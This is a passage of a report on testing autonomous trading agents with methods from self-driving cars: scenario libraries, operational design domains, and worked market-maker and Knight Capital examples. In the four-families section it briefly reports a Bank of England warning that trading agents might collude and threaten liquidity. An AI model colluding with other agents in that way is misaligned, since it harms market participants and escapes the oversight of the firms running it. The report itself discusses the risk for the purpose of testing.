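# Testing Trading Agents with Methods from Autonomous Driving: Scenario Libraries, Operational Design Domains and Domain Randomization

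## What is being borrowed, and why would a trading agent need it?

A trading agent is software that decides what to buy and sell and sends the orders to a market without a person approving each one. Some follow rules a programmer wrote, and others learned their behaviour from data. Both kinds can lose a lot of money within minutes, so firms test them before letting them trade, usually against past prices.

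Developers of self-driving vehicles have a similar problem, because a car also has to act on its own in situations nobody planned for. They test with catalogues of traffic situations, write down the limits within which a vehicle may operate, and train driving software in simulations whose details vary at random. Researchers have already tried randomized training on trading tasks. No published framework seems to adapt the catalogues or written limits for trading agents, although some existing financial practices resemble them.

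### Order books and the agents that use them

Most large exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, which is the queue of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. A limit order states the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits in the queue if nobody will trade at that price yet. A market order trades at once at the best prices available. Spooner and Savani (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, give this small example of a book:

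| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 101.00 | 12 |
| Sell | 100.50 | 13 |
| Buy | 100.00 | 35 |
| Buy | 99.75 | 3 |
| Buy | 99.50 | 11 |

The lowest selling price is 100.50 and the highest buying price is 100.00. The difference of 0.50 is the spread, and the point halfway between them, 100.25, is the mid-price. A market order to buy 20 shares would take all 13 shares at 100.50 and then 7 of the 12 at 101.00, so the buyer would pay an average of 100.675 a share and the lowest selling price would rise to 101.00. A limit order to buy 10 shares at 100.00 would instead wait behind the 35 shares already queued at that price, because exchanges typically rank orders by price and then by time of arrival.

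A market maker posts both a buying and a selling price and earns the difference. In the book above, a market maker that bids 99.50 and asks 101.00, for 100 shares each way, makes 150 if both orders fill. If only the buy order fills and the mid-price then drops to 97.50, the market maker holds 100 shares worth 200 less than they cost. The risk of such a loss is called inventory risk, and much of a market maker's skill lies in keeping it small.

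Execution agents carry out a trade that someone else has decided on. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a pension fund that wants to reduce its holding in a share. One large market order would push down the price the fund receives, so a broker's software splits the order into smaller ones and spreads them over time.

Hedging agents protect a position that their owner already holds. For example, a bank that has sold options on a share can offset its exposure by trading the share, but every trade costs money, so the agent has to choose how closely to follow the price. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) lists hedging, market making and execution among the problems for which researchers train learning agents in simulation.

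### How far autonomous trading has got

Automated trading is old. In 2018, Spooner and Savani cited estimates that automated systems accounted for more than 60% of the volume on some very active markets. Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*, quotes Liz Martin, head of Coinbase Institutional, as saying that algorithmic traders "have been using machine learning forever". Agents built on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, are newer, and brokers now offer them to the public.

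The US retail broker Robinhood (2026) announced in September that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for AI agents since May. The agents it is adding to its own app need the customer's approval for each trade by default. While that setting is on, a person makes the final decision, so the software is not quite a trading agent. Ang reports similar features at the cryptocurrency exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit. Ang also reports a prediction by Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain analytics firm Nansen, that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028.

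It is less clear how widely financial firms use trading agents. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of responding firms were piloting or deploying agentic AI, and 23% were past the pilot stage. About four in ten used AI for "trading and portfolio intelligence", but that label also fits software that only advises a human trader, so the figure does not show how many firms have agents placing orders. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of surveyed firms have generative AI in production.

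The traders in St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, doubt that trading agents will arrive soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious stake in the answer, but Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, also advise scepticism about claims of AI adoption, because firms have neither a clear definition nor a way to gauge the return. Regulators are watching nonetheless. The Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, described AI as "reshaping finance at speed".

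### An example agent

The running example is a learned market maker that quotes a single heavily traded share, with details taken from Spooner and Savani's agent. That agent learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Whenever the order book changes, it picks one of ten actions. Nine are pairs of buy and sell quotes at various distances from the mid-price, some with one quote closer than the other. The tenth is a market order that gets rid of inventory. Each limit order is for 1,000 shares, and once the agent's net position reaches 10,000 shares in either direction, it may only trade back towards zero.

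The choice of reward turned out to matter a great deal. The obvious reward is the profit since the last step:

profit = gains on filled orders, measured against the mid-price + inventory × change in mid-price

Agents that trained on this reward tended to build up large positions and live off price movements, and their learning was unstable. Spooner and Savani therefore removed a fraction η of any gain that came from holding inventory, while leaving the losses whole:

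reward = profit − max(0, η × inventory × change in mid-price)

The final agent combined this reward with a better description of the market's state. In HSBC shares it held an average position of about 100 shares, against roughly 2,700 for a simple strategy that always quoted at a fixed distance. Across ten European shares, it made money on average in seven, broke even in one and lost money in two. These respectable results came entirely from recorded data.

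### Replay tests, reactive simulators and the gap to reality

A simulator is software that stands in for the market, so that an agent can trade without putting money at risk. The simplest form is the replay test, in which the agent trades against recorded data that doesn't respond to its actions. Most people in finance call this a backtest, and Balch and colleagues describe it as by far the most common method.

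Spooner and Savani used replay throughout. Their simulator rebuilt the order books of the ten shares from eight months of 2010 data. The agent's orders could not move the recorded market, which the researchers defended by arguing that the orders were small compared with total trading. Because the data gave only the total number of shares at each price, they also had to guess whether a cancelled order had stood ahead of the agent's in the queue, which a live agent would find out. They assumed that cancellations were spread evenly along the queue.

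Replay is still used for learned agents. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) has its agent trade against historical order books, and acknowledges that other participants' orders do not respond to the agent.

In a reactive simulator, other participants do respond. Balch and colleagues filled an artificial market with 100 simple software traders, each of which decided at random whether to buy or sell and then set a price from its own estimate of the share's value. Because these traders looked at current prices, an order from the agent under test could change what they did next. Such a market can also produce conditions that have never occurred. According to Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, a simulator that ignores how a market maker's own orders affect the market overstates the market maker's profits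 and understates its risk.

The weak point of these simulations is that their traders may not behave like real ones. Vyetrenko and colleagues collected statistical regularities of real markets and checked simulated markets against them. In real markets, for example, volatile periods cluster together and extreme price moves are more common than they would be under a bell curve. Simulations with a more varied population of software traders came closer to reality than those with purely random traders, but significant discrepancies remained.

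An agent can therefore do well in either kind of simulator and then do badly in live trading. Roboticists use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the loss of performance when a system trained or tested in simulation is used in the real world.

### What a profitable backtest leaves open

A backtest estimates what an agent would have earned on past days if its trades had not affected the market. For the example market maker, the test data covered 40 trading days. Two versions of it could differ only in what they do when the other buyers vanish from the order book. One stops quoting, and the other keeps buying for as long as the price falls. If the buyers never vanished during the 40 days, both versions earn the same profit, and a developer who looks only at profit has no reason to prefer the safer one.

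More data helps only if it covers different conditions. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of trading systems based on large language models. Only four reported separate results for at least two regimes, which are periods when conditions such as volatility and liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) stay roughly stable. Of ten studies that used real market prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test lasting a year or more.

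Other problems inflate the profit figure itself. Developers often try many settings and report the one that did best. Xu and colleagues found that the designers of one system, FinMem, chose its risk level based on its return during the test period. A language model's training data may also include text about the test period, so that the model can partly recall the outcome. Leaving out costs inflates the figure too. One reproduction of the TradingAgents system had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them.

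*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) compares the returns of nearly 1,700 investment strategies before and after launch. The average volatility-adjusted return was 4.1% in the twelve months before launch and 1.0% in the first twelve months of live operation, a larger drop than sampling noise could explain. These strategies were not market makers working an order book, so the size of the drop may not transfer to the example agent, but it is still a good reason to ask for evidence beyond backtests.

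### The three methods

A scenario is a described sequence of events that the system under test must handle, and a scenario library is a maintained collection from which developers draw their tests. In a typical driving scenario, a car in the next lane of a motorway cuts in front of the test vehicle and then brakes. Developers can describe this in words, give ranges for the speeds and distances, or fix every number. They can then test each new version of the software in the same situation, even if no recent test drive included it. A comparable scenario for the example agent might be a big seller arriving just after the agent has built up a large holding of shares.

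An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which an automated system is supposed to work. For a driverless taxi, these might be mapped streets in one city, speeds below a certain limit and no snow. If snow starts to fall, the taxi should refuse new trips or find a safe place to stop. The developer only has to show that the taxi can drive within its domain and recognise when it is leaving it. For a market maker, the limits might be on volatility or the number of shares waiting in the order book.

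Domain randomization is a training method in which the developer repeatedly draws the simulation's parameters at random, so that reality resembles one more random variation. A developer might train a driving policy on roads whose grip and lighting differ from run to run. If the policy copes with all of them, it has had less opportunity to depend on the quirks of any one simulator. In a simulated market, the developer could vary how often orders arrive or how strongly prices swing.

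### Two questions about the transfer

These methods may work less well in markets, where other participants can profit by adapting to the agent. Most drivers near a self-driving car want to avoid a collision as much as its passengers do. But a trader who notices that a market maker always lowers its quotes after a run of sales has a reason to cause such a run and then buy at the lower price. A scenario library that was adequate in January could be out of date by June because other traders had studied the agent. Testers would need to measure how often this happens to a small market maker in a busy share, and how much it costs.

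The other question is whether the agent's own orders change the market enough to spoil the test. Cars also influence the traffic around them, but a market maker's quotes are part of the order book that everyone else reads. If Spooner and Savani were right that small orders have a negligible effect, developers could run many market scenarios on recorded data at little expense. Otherwise, even a well-chosen scenario needs a simulator whose traders respond realistically, and Vyetrenko and colleagues found that realism lacking.

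## How do driving developers turn open roads into a finite set of tests?

Test drives, like backtests, are limited to the events that happen to occur. A developer who wanted to compare a car's crashes in ordinary traffic with those of human drivers would have to drive it for a very long time, because serious crashes are rare. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a self-driving car would have to drive to show convincingly that it matches that record.

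### How many miles would be enough?

Suppose that a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the car's true rate is below p, the developer has to drive so far that a car with a rate of exactly p would have only a 5% chance of getting there without a death:

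(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(0.05) / p

Since −ln(0.05) is close to 3, the required distance is about three divided by the rate. For the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Less serious events need less driving. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the best case for injuries, in which nobody is hurt, would take only a few million miles.

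Fleets are much larger now. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, listed 3,067 vehicles in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. At Kalra and Paddock's pace, that many cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But a fleet of that size is already on public roads, so the evidence arrives after the release it was supposed to justify. The developer will probably also have changed the software by then, and will have to argue that miles driven on the old version still count.

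A contributor to a system-safety mailing list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that the calculation treats the car as a complete unknown. Developers take many precautions when building such a vehicle, so it would be more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. The objection is fair, but developers need evidence for that confidence, and a good part of it comes from scenario tests.

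### One cut-in at three levels of detail

In a scenario test, the developer chooses the situation instead of waiting for it to occur. The usual way of describing these situations comes from Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. They developed it in discussion with members of PEGASUS, a German government-funded project on how to test automated driving.

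They proposed describing each situation at three levels, because experts who discuss hazards need plain language, engineers who write technical requirements need measurable limits, and a simulator needs exact numbers. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, preferably from an agreed vocabulary. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range.

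Here is a cut-in at all three levels. The ranges come from *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which took them from recorded driving. The concrete values are made up.

| Level | Description of the cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car in the next lane moves into the test vehicle's lane, a short way ahead |
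| Logical | Gap when the car changes lanes: up to 90 m. Rate at which the gap changes: −20 to +10 m/s |
| Concrete | Gap: 20 m. Rate of change: −8 m/s |

A negative rate means that the gap is shrinking. In the concrete scenario, the vehicles would touch after 2.5 seconds if neither changed speed. Suppose the test vehicle takes 0.6 seconds to react. The gap is then 15.2 metres, and gentle braking at about 2.1 m/s² is enough to match the other car's speed in time. With a starting gap of 8 metres, only 3.2 metres would be left, and the vehicle would have to brake at 10 m/s², which most cars can't do on most roads. One logical scenario can therefore contain both trivial and impossible tests.

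A logical scenario can also specify how likely each value is, or rule out combinations that make no sense. For example, a car that overtakes another must be the faster of the two. Developers turn a concrete scenario into a test case by adding criteria for passing and failing, as *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains. The vehicle might fail if it hits anything or comes within one second of a collision.

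The choice of parameters affects which tests a vehicle fails. UN Regulation 157, which sets the rules for approving automated lane-keeping systems, describes a cut-in mainly by the starting speeds of the two vehicles, the sideways speed of the one changing lanes and the distance between them. In this description, the car changing lanes keeps a constant forward speed, which real drivers often don't do. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) tested how much such simplifications matter in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, using 362 cut-ins from drone footage of German motorways. They simulated each cut-in at ten following distances with four models of a careful driver. Then they reduced the cut-ins to a few parameters, repeated the simulations and compared the failures.

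The two sets of results often disagreed. Agreement improved when the researchers added the other car's average acceleration as a parameter. It usually got much worse when they treated the lane change as instantaneous, because the driver then had less time to react and failed tests they would have passed with the recorded lane change. In another scenario, where the car ahead brakes, tests using the regulation's parameters tended to miss real failures. De Gelder and Op den Camp want the regulation to require manufacturers to justify their choice of parameters.

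### Where the scenarios come from

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes scenarios drawn from experts, accident records and recordings of everyday driving. Experts can list only the scenarios they think of. Accident records mostly describe the mistakes of human drivers, and software may make different ones. Recordings are plentiful but rarely show danger. The German footage contained 2,992 cut-ins among roughly 110,000 vehicles but no collisions or near-collisions, so the researchers had to vary the following distances themselves.

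Finding scenarios in a recording is largely automatic. Software tags each activity, such as braking or changing lanes, with a start and end time, then searches for the combination of tags that defines a cut-in. Each match is a concrete scenario. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how the developer assigns it to an existing logical scenario or, if none fits, creates a new one. A large enough collection also shows how often each gap and speed occurs, which matters for estimating risk.

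No organisation has recordings from everywhere. Most scenario databases cover one region or country, and each has its own format. The EU-funded project SUNRISE therefore built a "federation layer", which lets users search many databases from one place. A user specifies the vehicle's operational design domain and gets relevant scenarios from all the connected databases. Each database keeps its own structure and needs only an interface to the shared layer. A second project, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well the selected scenarios cover the domain, and a record of each search so that others can reconstruct it later.

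### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the extent to which a set of tests includes the situations that matter. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) reports that developers usually measure it one factor at a time, or for combinations of two or three factors. Suppose ten factors, such as weather and road type, can each take five values. That gives 50 single values and 1,125 pairs of values to cover, which is manageable, but almost 9.8 million combinations of all ten. A test set could therefore include every pair and still miss nearly all of the full combinations.

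Mühlenstädt and Bause try to capture more of the traffic scene at once by drawing it as a graph. Each road user is a point, and lines between the points show who is following whom, who is alongside and who is coming the other way. For example, two cars in one lane with a third beside them make a graph with three points and two lines. Their software searches recorded traffic for a hand-made list of such patterns and calculates how much of the traffic fits one. They also train a neural network to place similar scenes close together, so that developers can look for odd scenes that fit no pattern.

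*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of 95 kinds of traffic conflict from a large US study of human drivers. People label some short video clips with the conflicts they contain, and a large vision-language model trained on those labels then labels many more. That model takes a lot of computing power to run, so the researchers train a small one to predict its labels from data the vehicle's software has already computed. A developer can then see which conflicts are rare or absent in a set of recordings, though the small model may copy the large one's mistakes.

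A third approach starts from what the vehicle has to be able to do. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, list 21 behaviours, such as changing lanes on a motorway or turning left across oncoming traffic. They combine each behaviour with the conditions in which the vehicle may have to perform it. To organise those conditions, they use a model from PEGASUS with six layers:

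- road geometry
- road furniture and traffic rules
- temporary changes, such as roadworks
- moving objects
- weather and other environmental conditions
- digital information

These methods use different lists, so a claim of 90% coverage would mean something different under each. Menzel and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that developers had systematic ways to pick test values but no way to decide what counted as meaningful coverage. Eight years later, Shinde and colleagues still describe how to define meaningful coverage as an open research area. They also cite earlier work which found that statistical confidence in highly automated vehicles requires more scenarios than anyone can feasibly compute.

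### From test results to a risk estimate

A list of passes and failures does not show how dangerous a vehicle is, because some scenarios are much more common than others. Developers can correct for this by weighting each result by how often the scenario occurs:

crash rate = sum over all scenarios of (frequency of the scenario × probability of a crash in it)

The numbers in the following example are invented. They divide all cut-ins into three groups.

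| Cut-in | Share of all cut-ins | Probability of a crash | Contribution to the crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of room | 98.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Tight | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| Very tight | 0.1% | 1 in 50 | 0.00002 |

The total is 0.00003, or about one crash in 33,000 cut-ins. Two-thirds of it comes from the rarest group, whose frequency is also the hardest to measure. If very tight cut-ins were twice as common on the road as in the recordings, the crash rate would rise by two-thirds. The total also leaves out any situation that nobody has listed, however dangerous it is.

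Op den Camp and de Gelder also multiply by the severity of the crash, so that a minor collision counts for less than a fatal one. This gives an estimate of overall risk that a regulator can compare with the risk from human drivers.

### Searching for rare failures

If a developer simulated cut-ins in the proportions of the table, 989 of every 1,000 would have plenty of room and reveal nothing. Importance sampling is a way to avoid this waste. The developer simulates dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on the road, and then gives each result a smaller weight to compensate:

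weight = frequency on the road / frequency in the tests

For example, if very tight cut-ins make up half of the simulated tests instead of 0.1%, each of them gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002. The estimated crash rate is still correct on average, and a reliable estimate takes far fewer simulations. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) cites a study in which importance sampling made the evaluation of lane changes 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than simulating everyday driving. However, the developer has to guess in advance which situations are dangerous. If the vehicle has a weakness in situations that the tests rarely include, the estimate may look precise and still be far too low.

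Li and colleagues tried to estimate the crash rate with even fewer tests, only 5 to 20. They used four simple driving models as stand-ins for the unknown vehicle and searched for a small set of cut-ins that would give a good estimate for all four. With 20 tests, the average error in the crash rate was 0.00085, compared with 0.00605 for cut-ins drawn at their natural frequency. But the vehicle's true crash rate was only 0.0003, so the average error was still almost three times the rate itself. Twenty tests are therefore too few to confirm that a vehicle crashes this rarely, though they might reveal one that crashes far more often.

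Developers can also have a learning program look for failures. In adaptive stress testing, the program controls part of the simulation, such as the movements of pedestrians, and gets a reward when the vehicle fails. The reward is larger for likely sequences of events than for far-fetched ones, which steers the search towards failures that might really happen. Dense reinforcement learning trains only on the few moments that matter for safety. Feng and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in 2023, and *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) also uses it. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites work of this kind as evidence that learned methods can actively expose failures.

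A search can find failures that aren't the vehicle's fault. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, complain that many methods create situations that no vehicle could handle, like the 8-metre cut-in described above, and then blame the software for the crash. They also warn about tests that are too easy. A car that drives through a green light without changing speed may be driving well, or it may be ignoring traffic lights.

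Their more worrying result is that a car that passes one test may fail a related test that nobody ran. Developers tend to assume that a car that copes with a hard version of a scenario will also cope with an easier one, and that a car that can complete a manoeuvre from the start could complete it from any point along the way. Without these assumptions, a handful of concrete scenarios can't represent a whole range. The researchers tested eight openly available autopilots, and most violated the assumptions. Commercial systems may be more consistent, but a developer would have to check this before relying on a small test set.

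### Situations missing from the library

ISO 21448, the industry's main standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. Developers can test the known ones directly. For the unknown ones, the standard recommends exploring real roads and running fleets for a long time, which brings back some of the mileage problem. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways to reduce road testing and concluded that none could fully replace it. It also found no general agreement on how much testing is needed.

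Driving systems can fail in situations that their developers had already thought of. Waymo's trouble with school buses is a useful example because the company has published the cause. Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses.

According to Waymo's recall filing, the cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August then changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Afterwards, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

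So Waymo had considered school buses, and the situation would have counted as covered in any library that included "a school bus has stopped with its stop arm out". The failure depended on the details of the concrete scenarios and their pass criteria. The car had to stay stopped for as long as the arm was out, even if its software inferred that it was blocking the bus. A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have passed the faulty software. Rerunning the old tests after the August release could have exposed the fault only if at least one of them continued long enough after the car stopped.

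Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and that the company said the cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. The school district in Austin, Texas, was not satisfied. It had documented 19 violations by late November, according to an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reported that the count had reached 24 by January, even though Waymo had tested its software on real school buses in Austin in December.

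One of the later incidents had a different cause, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it. A simulation with only a car and a bus could not have produced this failure, because the mistake was the assistant's. The developer would have to include the assistant in the test too.

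In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not reached a conclusion, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

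## What would a scenario library for trading agents contain?

The three levels of description are fairly easy to apply to markets, but choosing the situations is harder. Nobody seems to have published a scenario library for trading agents, so the worked scenario and the four families below were constructed for this report, though Knight Capital's losses and the central banks' exercises are documented.

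### A large seller and an emptying order book

The example market maker sends orders of 1,000 shares and may hold at most 10,000. It is most exposed when somebody sells heavily and other market makers withdraw, because it may then be one of the few buyers left. In the functional scenario, a large seller arrives while the agent already holds some shares, and other market makers cancel most of their buy orders.

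For the concrete test, suppose that 5 million shares normally change hands in a trading day of 500 minutes, or 10,000 a minute.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the sale | 1% to 20% of a normal day's volume | 4% (200,000 shares) |
| Speed (the seller's share of all trading during the sale) | 10% to 60% | 50% |
| Other buy orders withdrawn | 0% to 95% | 80% |
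| Time taken to withdraw them | 1 second to 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| News | None, or news that cuts the share's value by up to 10% | None |
| Agent's position at the start | −10,000 to +10,000 shares | +4,000 shares |

At a speed of 50%, the seller trades as much as everyone else combined, so the sale takes 20 minutes. The developer would have to exclude impossible combinations. For example, a sale of 20% of the day's volume at a speed of 10% would take 900 minutes, which is longer than the trading day.

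Most of these ranges are guesses that a developer would replace with figures from market recordings. The faulty software that the US broker Knight Capital ran in 2012 gives some support for the upper end for speed. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in 37 stocks, and their prices moved by more than 10%.

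Suppose the price starts at 100.00 and falls steadily to 97.00 during the sale. Without news, it then recovers to 98.50, because the seller had no special reason to think the shares were worth less. With bad news, it stays at 97.00. One version of the agent stops buying and keeps its 4,000 shares. A second keeps buying 1,000 shares each time the price falls by half a point, until it reaches its limit of 10,000. A third sells everything at once with a market order, at an average of 99.00 because so few buyers remain.

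| Version | Loss when the price is lowest | Final loss without news | Final loss with bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops buying | 12,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Keeps buying | 19,500 | 4,500 | 19,500 |
| Sells everything | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

If there is no news, the version that keeps buying does better than the one that stops, but it does much worse if there is. A developer who ran only the concrete scenario in the first table would therefore get a misleading answer. As with Waymo's school buses, the test also has to continue after the sale ends, or it will miss the recovery.

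Selling everything loses the least in both cases, but it adds 4,000 shares of selling to a market that has just lost most of its buyers. One small agent doing this hardly matters, but twenty doing it in the same minute would sell 80,000 shares, eight times as many as the large seller. So besides profit and loss, the developer should record measurements such as the agent's largest position, how many shares it sold by market order, and how long it stopped quoting. The developer should also set the limits for passing before seeing the results.

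The table treats the price as fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. In a real test, the developer would fix the behaviour of the seller and the other market makers and let the price follow, because the agent's own orders can move it.

Some losses are unavoidable. If the agent starts with 10,000 shares and nearly every buyer leaves within a second, any market maker would lose money, just as no car could cope with the 8-metre cut-in. The developer could therefore run a simple, cautious market maker through the same scenario and count a failure only if the agent does clearly worse. De Gelder and Op den Camp's models of a careful driver could serve a similar purpose for cars.

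### Four families of scenarios

Driving developers have the six layers from PEGASUS to remind them of what a scenario might involve. A similar list for markets could start with these four families:

| Family | Example | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Market conditions | Volatility doubles within an hour | Size and speed of the change, shares waiting in the order book |
| Behaviour of others | Other market makers withdraw together | How many withdraw, how fast, when they return |
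| Venue events | The exchange halts trading while the agent holds shares | Length of the halt, price when trading resumes |
| Faults in the agent's own system | The agent quotes from old prices | Age of the prices, time until somebody notices |

Scenarios about market conditions are the easiest to build, since recordings contain many calm and volatile days. Scenarios about other participants' behaviour are harder, partly because some of those participants may soon be AI agents too. Breeden argued in June that if many firms used agents with similar training, those agents could "amplify volatility in stress", according to The Next Web (2026). Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents might also collude and threaten the supply of liquidity.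 A library could cover the concern about volatility with a version of the large-seller scenario in which the other market makers run copies of the agent under test. This would show the developer whether the copies all sell everything at once, a result that the three-version table leaves out.

Venue events have no close equivalent on the road. An exchange can stop trading in a share, and many exchanges open and close the day with an auction, in which they collect orders and then match them at a single price. The example agent acts only when the order book changes, so a halt that freezes the book may leave the agent idle until trading resumes, perhaps at a much lower price and with its old orders still waiting. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the exchange treats those orders, so the developer would need a separate test for each exchange.

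### Knight Capital and the eighth server

A developer can base scenarios for faults in the agent's own system on the SEC's account of what happened at Knight, which handled around a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight's order router was a trading agent, though a rule-based one, because it split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges without human approval.

In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, a feature of its router, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter to another part of the software in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused Power Peg's switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers.

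When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg on 212 customer orders, and without the counter it kept sending orders after the customers had all their shares. In about 45 minutes the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

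Several safeguards failed. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing blocked orders once the account exceeded it. Knight also capped the prices at which the router could trade, but the cap did not apply to orders that arrived early for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of this kind. A tester who checked the cap only during normal trading would have missed this gap, which is a good reason to combine faults with venue events.

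The staff then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

In a functional scenario based on this case, some servers might still run the old version after a software release when the market opens. The scenario's logical form could vary the number of outdated servers, the number of incoming orders and the response of the staff, who might do nothing, disconnect the router or reverse the release. The test would require that the router never send more shares than the customer ordered, and that a separate control cut it off within seconds if it did. A backtest would be very unlikely to find this fault, because the error was in how Knight installed the software, and the router's strategy could still have worked perfectly on any recorded day.

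Knight had a smaller accident ten months earlier, in October 2011. Over a weekend, it used test data to check that its systems could recover from a disaster. On Monday morning a market-making desk was still quoting from the test data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by changing that one system and adding an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand" from recurring. In scenario terms, Knight covered one concrete scenario when it needed to cover the functional scenario, in which any of its systems might send orders that it shouldn't.

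### The scenarios finance already uses

Financial regulators have long used imagined crises, mainly to test whether institutions could survive them. In a bank stress test, the regulator describes a severe downturn and calculates whether each bank would have enough capital left at the end. The Bank of England plans to run such a test every other year from 2025 (*Stress testing the UK banking system*). The scenario gives figures for variables such as world trade and gas prices but contains no order book, so an order-book agent would have nothing to respond to.

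In a reverse stress test, a firm assumes that its business has failed and works back to events that could have caused the failure. This resembles the search for rare failures in driving simulations, but it covers the whole firm. A bank might conclude that it would fail if it lost access to short-term loans, but learn nothing about how its market-making software behaves.

The system-wide exploratory scenario comes closer, because it deals with how firms react to each other. The Bank of England (2024) described a hypothetical sudden geopolitical crisis to around 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds, and gave them daily figures for about 40 market variables over ten business days. The firms reported how the shock would affect them and what they would do. The Bank combined their answers, worsened the scenario to reflect them, and asked the firms whether they would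 now act differently. Unlike a replay test, the scenario therefore responded to the participants, though only once.

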